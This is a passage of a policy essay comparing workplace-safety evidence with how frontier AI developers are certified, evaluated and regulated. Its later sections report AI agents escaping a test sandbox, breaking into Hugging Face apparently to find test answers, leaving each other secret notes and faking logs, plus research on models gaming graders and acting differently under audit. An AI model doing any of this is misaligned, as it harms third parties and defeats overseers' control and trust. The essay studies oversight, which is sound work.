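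Inspectors visited about 80% of the workplaces they drew, so an actual visit reduced injuries by nearer 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. These figures are probably a little low, because over the next three years inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that were not drawn. Dividing the 3% by the difference between 80% and 24% gives a rough estimate of just over 5%, although the later visits had less time to reduce injuries. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, or about $4,250 per injury prevented. RAND values preventing an injury at $15,000 to $50,000.

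Several things could explain why the federal effect was smaller than California's. The federal study used the regulator's own injury data, and firms may have recorded more of their injuries after an inspection, which would hide some of the benefit. The Californian firms were also small, with 34 employees on average, and a single inspection may change more at a small firm than at a large one. The true effects may also be similar, since the federal estimate of 3% to 4% is inside California's confidence interval.

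*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies, most of them observational, and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. Results varied so much between the studies that this average means little. Two newer studies, one using data from the federal programme, gave a figure of 11%. The estimates shrink from 25% in the pooled studies to 9% with random selection and a matched comparison group, and to 3% with a lottery. Differences between the workplaces may account for some of this, but weaker study designs often overstate a programme's effect. No one has assigned safety certificates by lottery, and the 14% from Alberta comes from a matched study of volunteers. These numbers therefore don't show that certification works better than inspection.

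Inspections seem to work better when they have consequences. Schubert and colleagues report that inspections were more effective when they led to formal orders, and that high penalties made enforcement more effective while low ones did not. Adding a consultation for managers also helped in some studies. But orders do not always work. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Health and Safety in the Workplace* looked at companies that inspectors had visited at least three times in six years. In construction, 65% of them had repeatedly received orders about fall hazards. Inspectors return most often to the worst firms, so this figure is weak evidence about typical builders, but it does show that many firms continue to have fall hazards after being ordered to fix them.

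In the same testimony, Levine warned against judging voluntary programmes by their members' injury rates. Workplaces in the federal Voluntary Protection Programs report injury rates far below their industry's average, but a below-average rate is a condition of joining and staying. In Levine's example, 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods, which have no effect. Two years later, some of the firms qualify because they happen to have had few injuries. The members then have low injury rates and a record of improvement, entirely by chance. A fair study would have to include the firms that tried the methods and never qualified.

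### Why the same system works in some firms

Certification is supposed to reduce injuries in four steps, according to *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022). Auditors help the firm find weaknesses in its system, the firm improves processes such as risk assessment, the better processes lead to practical measures such as fall protection, and those measures reduce injuries. Most studies look only at certification and injuries, and not at the steps between them.

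Madsen and colleagues surveyed Danish workplaces, 630 with a certified system and 1,917 without. They asked about processes, such as management commitment and workplace assessments, and separately about practical prevention, such as efforts to reduce physical risks. Certified workplaces scored higher on both. If the answers are accurate, most certificates in Denmark therefore probably reflect real safety work. The answers came from managers and employee representatives describing their own workplaces, and when the two disagreed on a yes-or-no question, the researchers counted it as a yes.

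Two worrying groups were not visible in the averages. A small number of certified workplaces scored considerably lower than uncertified ones. Another small number had many processes but little practical prevention, so the second step in the chain had not led to the third.

In an earlier review, published in 2020, Madsen and colleagues concluded that the effects of certified systems depend heavily on context. They identified five conditions that help a system work: the firm integrates safety with the rest of the business, it is able to organise and learn, its senior and line managers give safety priority, it adapts the standard to its own work, and it pays attention to whether procedures turn into practical prevention.

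A workplace could have every document the standard requires and still address hazards late or not at all. If a factory's purchasing department orders a new press without consulting the safety manager, the hazard assessment happens after the press is bolted to the floor, when changing it is expensive. A hospital that copies a factory's safety system may keep excellent records of machine inspections but have no plan for violent patients.

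It is also easy to blame context after a system has failed, because someone can always find a missing condition. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure the five conditions before firms are certified and predict which firms will improve. The effects in Alberta were larger in manufacturing than in oil and gas, which fits the explanation, but the researchers suggested reasons for that pattern only after they had seen it.

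The effect of certification can depend on the inspection rules around it. In Denmark, according to Madsen and colleagues, certified workplaces were exempt from visits by the labour inspectorate. The earlier Danish study, which found practically no change in severe accidents after certification, may therefore have compared workplaces that had auditors with workplaces that still faced inspectors. If the prospect of an inspection prevents a few per cent of injuries, a certificate that replaces it has to prevent as many to keep injuries from rising.

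## What frontier AI developers have adopted and what they must report

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also deal with both private auditors and public officials. Several hold certificates under an AI management standard. The developers publish their own policies on dangerous models, and since 1 January 2026 a California law has required them to report certain incidents to the state.

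### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard applies the same management cycle as ISO 45001 to the AI systems a company develops, provides or uses.

The main addition is the AI system impact assessment, in which a company must assess and document how a system could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications might list lawsuits among its own risks, but in the impact assessment it would also have to consider the applicants the model wrongly rejects.

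Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings, such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. The controls include testing a system before release, keeping logs of what it does, giving staff a way to raise concerns and planning how to tell users about an incident. The company compares its own measures with this list and writes a "statement of applicability" explaining why it uses some controls and leaves out others. An auditor then checks the reasons and looks for evidence that the chosen controls are in use.

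The standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Like ISO 45001, it sets no required result, such as a maximum error rate or a test that a model must pass. If a developer finds that its model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, the developer must assess the risk, decide how to address it and have managers approve whatever risk remains. It could conform by blocking all requests for such help, or by blocking some and recording that managers accepted the remaining risk.

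CEPA, a think tank on European policy, calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark" but notes that it doesn't guarantee that Anthropic's Claude can't be misused or that OpenAI's ChatGPT will answer accurately.

### What the certificates cover

CEPA names AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, the office software Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Microsoft has a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, its AI assistants for office work. It has also announced certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service through which customers use AI models.

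Anthropic announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025. OpenAI's position is less clear. CEPA says OpenAI is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, and it may be right. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists the security and privacy standards that apply to each product and does not include ISO/IEC 42001, so a customer can't learn from it what the certificate would cover.

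Google and Microsoft describe scopes that list products for customers. Neither scope mentions training new models or the company's own use of unreleased models. Microsoft does refer to the "continuous development" of Copilot, so some development work is covered, but building an office assistant around a model is different from training the model. The full audit reports may define the scopes more broadly than these summaries.

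A gap here would matter because developers test and use new models internally before selling them. Similarly, a chemical company's certification would miss major hazards if it covered the warehouse but not the reactor.

Certification bodies that audit AI management systems have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, only since 2025. The unsigned reference page *ISO/IEC 42001* lists auditor competence, the calculation of audit time and certification documents among the subjects of ISO/IEC 42006. Competence is a concern because someone who has audited office software for years may never have seen a test for biological weapons knowledge. Anthropic's certificate predates ISO/IEC 42006. In January 2026, the British Standards Institution became the first body accredited under the UK accreditation service's scheme to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

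### Frontier safety frameworks

Since ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't list dangerous capabilities, developers have written their own lists in frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to produce a framework.

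The developer first defines a capability threshold, such as the ability to give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Staff then run evaluations, which may be sets of questions, practice tasks or trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model. If the model reaches the threshold, or staff can't rule out that it does, the developer adds safeguards. Common ones are a classifier, which is a separate program that reads a conversation and blocks dangerous answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

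Executives usually make the final decision. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Under that version, a model with "High" capability must have safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. The framework therefore covers the period before release, which the product certificates don't clearly do.

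The developer also writes the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for models that automate AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders need the underlying test results to tell whether a change corrects a badly drafted threshold or relaxes one that a model was about to reach.

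The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if a model crossed certain thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, objected that the third version of Anthropic's RSP gave up the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't show that risks were under control. He also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps the company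 had taken for safety, including strict biological safeguards.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has carried out the fullest outside test of such a system. It reviewed parts of the risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models, as of 15 July 2026, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

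Anthropic's case rests on several claims, so that if one is wrong, another may still hold. It argues that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring and restrictions would probably limit the harm from milder forms. Anthropic is less confident that its measures would prevent a catastrophe if a model were thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing, which it considers only "somewhat likely". It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than staff believe. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

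Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability is a much less reassuring reason than good safeguards would be, because it weakens as models become more capable.

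They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The public version also left out examples suggesting that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence indicated.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR says the changes it made after Anthropic's feedback were minor and did not affect its conclusions.

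METR then received much wider access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic had given six METR staff office space, company computers and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information.

With this kind of access, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So the company and its evaluator agreed on the level of risk but could still disagree about whether the models had crossed a threshold in the company's own policy.

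Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, which makes the conclusions harder for outsiders to judge without seeing that evidence.

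The risk report also described an ordinary operational failure. Anthropic runs classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it had a policy requiring them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors for about eleven months from May 2025.

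### Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

Governments have begun to attach legal duties to these voluntary systems. The table lists the rules for reporting incidents. The New York column gives the terms announced when the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
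| Reportable incident | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Safety incidents, with wording to be aligned with California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
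| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
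| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

California's law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury, even to one person. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Only this fourth kind can be reportable without anyone being harmed.

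The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text on the legal database CounselStack. If a company doesn't look for incidents and so doesn't discover them, the 15 days never begin.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they approach national and international standards, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. A company could cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the framework, but the law doesn't require one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries go through the same portal as incident reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal as confidential and usable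 by the public as well as developers.

A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. This gives the voluntary thresholds some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. In February 2026 a watchdog group made the first such accusation, against OpenAI over the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The $1 million fine is small for these companies, at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer large enough to owe it.

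New York's legislature had passed a broader definition in June 2025, which included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The state agreed to change the law before it was signed, and CalMatters (2025) cited a report that it would be "substantially rewritten" in 2026, mostly to match California's language.

Fines under the EU's rules can be far larger, since 3% of turnover is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. The AI Act leaves the deadline for reporting incidents vague, but a voluntary code of practice sets specific ones. Most leading developers have signed the code, though Meta has refused. Signatories send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The EU has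 postponed some of the Act's most demanding rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2027 and 2028, but these rules are separate from the duties on developers of general-purpose models.

### The incidents of 2026

The first big test of California's definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face, apparently reasoning that it might store the answers to their test.

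Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. According to Mission Local, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of the AI agents had discovered a message board where they left each other secret notes, and that 700 joined the attack. Some had faked parts of their activity logs.

The state says SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED also points to the exclusion for evaluations, but that seems less decisive because it covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. A lawyer might argue that the faked logs counted as deception outside such a test, but would still have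 to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In a factory, this would count as a near miss, or a minor accident that served as a warning, and ISO 45001 would have required an investigation of its causes. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but on narrow terms. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had responded. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

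Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Its model Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it gained access to other organisations' systems. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across transcripts that the search had missed. These contained the fourth incident, which happened in January.

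Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for a second review by Claude. That review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The number of incidents Anthropic knew about thus depended on how widely it searched, and would have stayed at three for longer if an outside evaluator hadn't asked for records.

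Companies also decide how to describe what they find. Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that statement. The misconfiguration explains how Claude got out, but not what it did next.

Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents, and that Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier case, in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. Most of what the public knows about such incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to disclose them, from victims and from journalists. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for them.

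It is still unknown what the state has received from developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the report lists no incidents, it could be because the year was safe, because incidents went unreported, or because few events can meet the definition.

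California is already adding to the law. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required yearly audits, has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). In September he also ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight followed on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

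### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, the UK and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six countries and ten companies and notes that the list is still open, which probably explains most of the difference. Neither list includes Google, Meta, the United States or China.

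Some of the commitments go further than SB 53. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which the published certificate scopes don't mention. The signatories also see value in sharing information about serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents and about "material precursor signals of serious harm". The break-in at Hugging Face would fit that description.

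The wording on outside testing is softer. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing practices, so a company that allows little access today could argue that it already complies. The signatories also agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The text sets no reporting deadline and no penalty. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks effective enforcement.

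## Which features carry over to AI developers

The companies that signed the Paris Call endorsed outside testing and sharing information about incidents, both of which other industries have practised for decades. Nobody has yet tested whether these measures prevent incidents at AI developers, so the best available evidence comes from other workplaces. A measure that reduced injuries in factories may help at an AI developer if the reason it worked also applies there.

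The table rates eight features. "Likely to carry over" means the workplace evidence is reasonably good and the same mechanism exists at AI developers. "Plausible but untested" means one of these two conditions is in doubt. "No support" means researchers looked for an effect on the relevant kind of harm and found none.

| Feature | Workplace evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification tied to controls | Strong for engineering controls | Likely to carry over for known hazards |
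| Incident and near-miss investigation | Fewer injuries in longitudinal and correlational studies | Likely to carry over |
| Auditor independence | More honest reports in an experiment | Likely to carry over |
| Staff participation and protected reporting | Slightly safer conditions in an experiment | Plausible but untested |
| Inspection with power to stop work | 3% to 9% fewer injuries after random inspections | Plausible but untested |
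| Management review | Not studied separately | Plausible but untested |
| Policy documents | No effect detected | No support |
| The certificate itself | 0% to 28% fewer injuries, no detected effect on chemical accidents | No support for severe incidents |

### How an AI developer differs from a factory

Factory safety methods suit ordinary failures at AI developers better than they suit dangers nobody has seen before. A factory's safety manager starts from a long list of known hazards, because machines such as presses can still injure people in the ways they did in 1950. A new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and its developer may discover them only after training it. Many failures at AI developers are more ordinary, though, such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers and the configuration error that let its model out of a cybersecurity test.

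The harm also falls on different people. When a press crushes a worker's hand, the employer loses a skilled worker and may pay higher insurance premiums. If a model helps someone spread a dangerous virus, most of the victims will have no connection with the developer. The developer therefore saves little by preventing the harm, unless courts make it pay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI law. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think that liability alone isn't enough. A company can't compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

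Researchers will also struggle to find a comparison group. The Alberta study could match thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. These companies also copy one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then usually became more interested in the practice. If rivals adopt a good practice within months, more people benefit, but researchers can no longer compare Anthropic with developers that lack it.

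Another difference is that an AI model may behave well because it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to aim for a high score from their grader, the automated process that marks their answers, instead of doing what their developers want. The two aims look identical as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. To separate them, the researchers took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained some copies further on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and other copies on documents describing the reverse.

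The models then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's influence therefore grew during training.

This could badly mislead an auditor. If the late copy believes that the auditor rewards honesty, ten trials have a 39% chance (0.91¹⁰) of showing no broken promises, even though the same model would break most of its promises under the other belief. OpenAI never released these copies, and safety training may weaken the effect. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods will remove it, because training has nothing to correct when a model correctly guesses what the grader rewards.

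Factory managers also behave differently when an auditor visits, but their machines run the same way, so an unguarded press is as dangerous during the audit as it was the day before. A car engine changes how it runs to pass an emissions test only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

### Controls for known and new hazards

Engineering controls have the strongest workplace evidence because they work whether or not anyone remembers to use them. AI developers have close equivalents, such as testing a model's hacking skills on computers with no physical connection to the internet. Telling the model that it is in a simulation is more like putting up a warning sign. In Anthropic's incidents, the model had only this kind of warning, and it got into other organisations' systems.

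A gap in a control matters more when somebody is looking for it. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of requests for help with bioweapons and runs on 90% of conversations. It blocks about 86% of such requests, by the formula used for the roofer's harness. But a roofer doesn't search for an unprotected edge, while a person who wants a weapon may try one route after another until they find a conversation the classifier doesn't cover, so the classifier could give almost no protection against that person.

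A developer can't rely on accident records to find a hazard that no earlier model posed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method aviation engineers also use. The analyst takes each action that is supposed to keep a system safe and asks how harm could follow if the action came too late, stopped too soon or never happened. For example, an analyst studying how a misbehaving model is switched off would ask what the model could do if the alert reached the engineer on duty six hours late.

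Analysts also have to look at how the parts work together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still cause harm when working as an agent with many tools over a long period. A developer that approved the model and each tool separately would miss this risk.

Controls for known hazards are likely to carry over to AI developers, but the workplace studies provide no evidence on whether a developer can recognise an entirely new danger in time.

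### Learning from incidents

Firms in British Columbia that investigated accidents badly had more injuries, and injury rates in California fell after inspectors cited firms for neglecting duties such as investigation. Neither result proves that investigations prevent injuries, but the mechanism is simple, since removing the cause of one accident also prevents others with the same cause. This effect should be at least as strong in software, where engineers may copy one wrong setting to hundreds of machines but can also correct it on all of them in a day.

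All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. If staff had found the January incident at the time instead of in August, they could have checked the partner's other tests for the same error.

Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from aviation, where near misses are often early signs of a later failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, describes how researchers are studying incident reporting and investigation in nuclear power and aviation to design similar systems for AI.

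Investigations help less with harms that are catastrophic the first time they happen. Factory managers can learn from a broken finger before anyone loses an arm. An AI developer may have only near misses to learn from, such as a model that escapes its sandbox and does little damage. A law that requires reports only after deaths or enormous losses leaves out most of this information.

### Staff who see a problem

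Worker committees in Bangladesh made factory conditions slightly safer when buyers enforced the rule requiring them, though nobody has shown that the committees reduced injuries. Factory workers notice hazards that managers don't, and have a strong reason to report them because they are the ones who get hurt.

Engineers at an AI developer also see problems first. They may know that a monitor has been off for a week, or that colleagues reran a test until the model passed. But they are rarely the ones a failure would hurt, and those who own shares in the company may lose money if a release is late. They therefore need more protection and encouragement to report problems than factory workers do. Brundage and colleagues conclude from aviation that a reporting channel works only if it is independent of the managers concerned and protects staff from retaliation.

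Recent firings at OpenAI may discourage staff from using such channels. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Colleagues may become more careful about what they tell outsiders, even though the firings do not prove retaliation.

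OpenAI also limits whom its outside assessors can talk to. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. An employee worried about a manager would probably prefer that the company not know about the conversation.

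### Evaluators inside the company

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to bring outside evaluators into their offices. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to employees. A certification auditor who visits for a few days can do little of this. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

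The programmes give assessors very different levels of access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The founder of another safety group told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

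Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these assessments. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

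Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. That right at least lets readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or couldn't look.

Independence matters as much as access. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully once the plants no longer chose and paid them and a second team rechecked their readings. Evaluators of AI developers still depend on their clients. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

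*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. That will be hard in such a small market. An evaluator with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its revenue if one left. Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but it hopes to return for a larger assessment in 2027 and needs OpenAI's permission.

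A public body could collect fees from all developers, choose the evaluators and send a second team to repeat some of the work. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. These changes would probably make the reports more honest, as they did in Gujarat. Whether they would also make the models safer depends on who acts on the reports, which in Gujarat was a regulator that could close a plant.

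*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security testers have good reason to work this way, because attackers could use a flaw that the company hasn't fixed. But the final report should list what the evaluators originally found. If it describes only the repaired system, readers can't judge how well the developer's own checks worked.

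### The power to stop work

Random government inspections modestly reduced workplace injuries, and inspections seem to work better when they lead to orders or large penalties. An embedded evaluator has no authority to impose either. Transluce's published terms let its staff look, report and complain to a board committee, but do not let them stop a test or a training run.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The legislation he outlined in November would also let the government block risky training. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The power over training is important because blocking a release would have come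 too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

Workplace inspectors have an easier job, however. They can see when a press lacks a guard that the rules require. An inspector deciding whether to stop a training run would have to predict what the model will be able to do. If two of every 100 runs were dangerous, and inspectors stopped 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones, they would stop about 12 runs, about ten of them safe. A government might accept stopping that many safe runs to prevent a catastrophe, but companies would contest the orders, and inspectors might become reluctant to issue them.

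An inspector could start with conditions that are easier to check. A rule might forbid a developer from running a hacking test until someone has confirmed that the test computers can't reach the internet, or from continuing training while required monitoring is off. Breaches of these rules are closer to the violations that workplace inspectors find, so the evidence from factories applies to them more directly.

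The workplace results came from public inspectors enforcing the law, so they are not evidence for a scheme in which AI companies decide together when to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow down.

### Management reviews and policy documents

No study has measured the effect of management reviews separately from the rest of a safety system. The reviews could work at an AI developer, because executives control the budget and decide when to release a model. But a yearly review would often come too late, since the company may release several models between reviews.

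Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest matching the timing of outside audits to how fast things change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, carry out a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for settings that can change daily. Executives could follow the same timetable for their own reviews. If the minutes show that executives have never delayed a release, moved staff or changed a safeguard after a review, the reviews are probably a formality.

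There is less evidence that written policies reduce incidents. In California, requiring firms to write a safety programme did not visibly reduce injuries. A written policy may not be enough for AI developers either. Anthropic had a policy requiring bioweapon classifiers, but for months the classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations.

A policy may matter more when California can fine a developer for breaking it, provided the wording is precise. The state and the public can check whether a developer has kept a commitment such as "no hacking tests on computers connected to the internet".

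### Four levels of auditing

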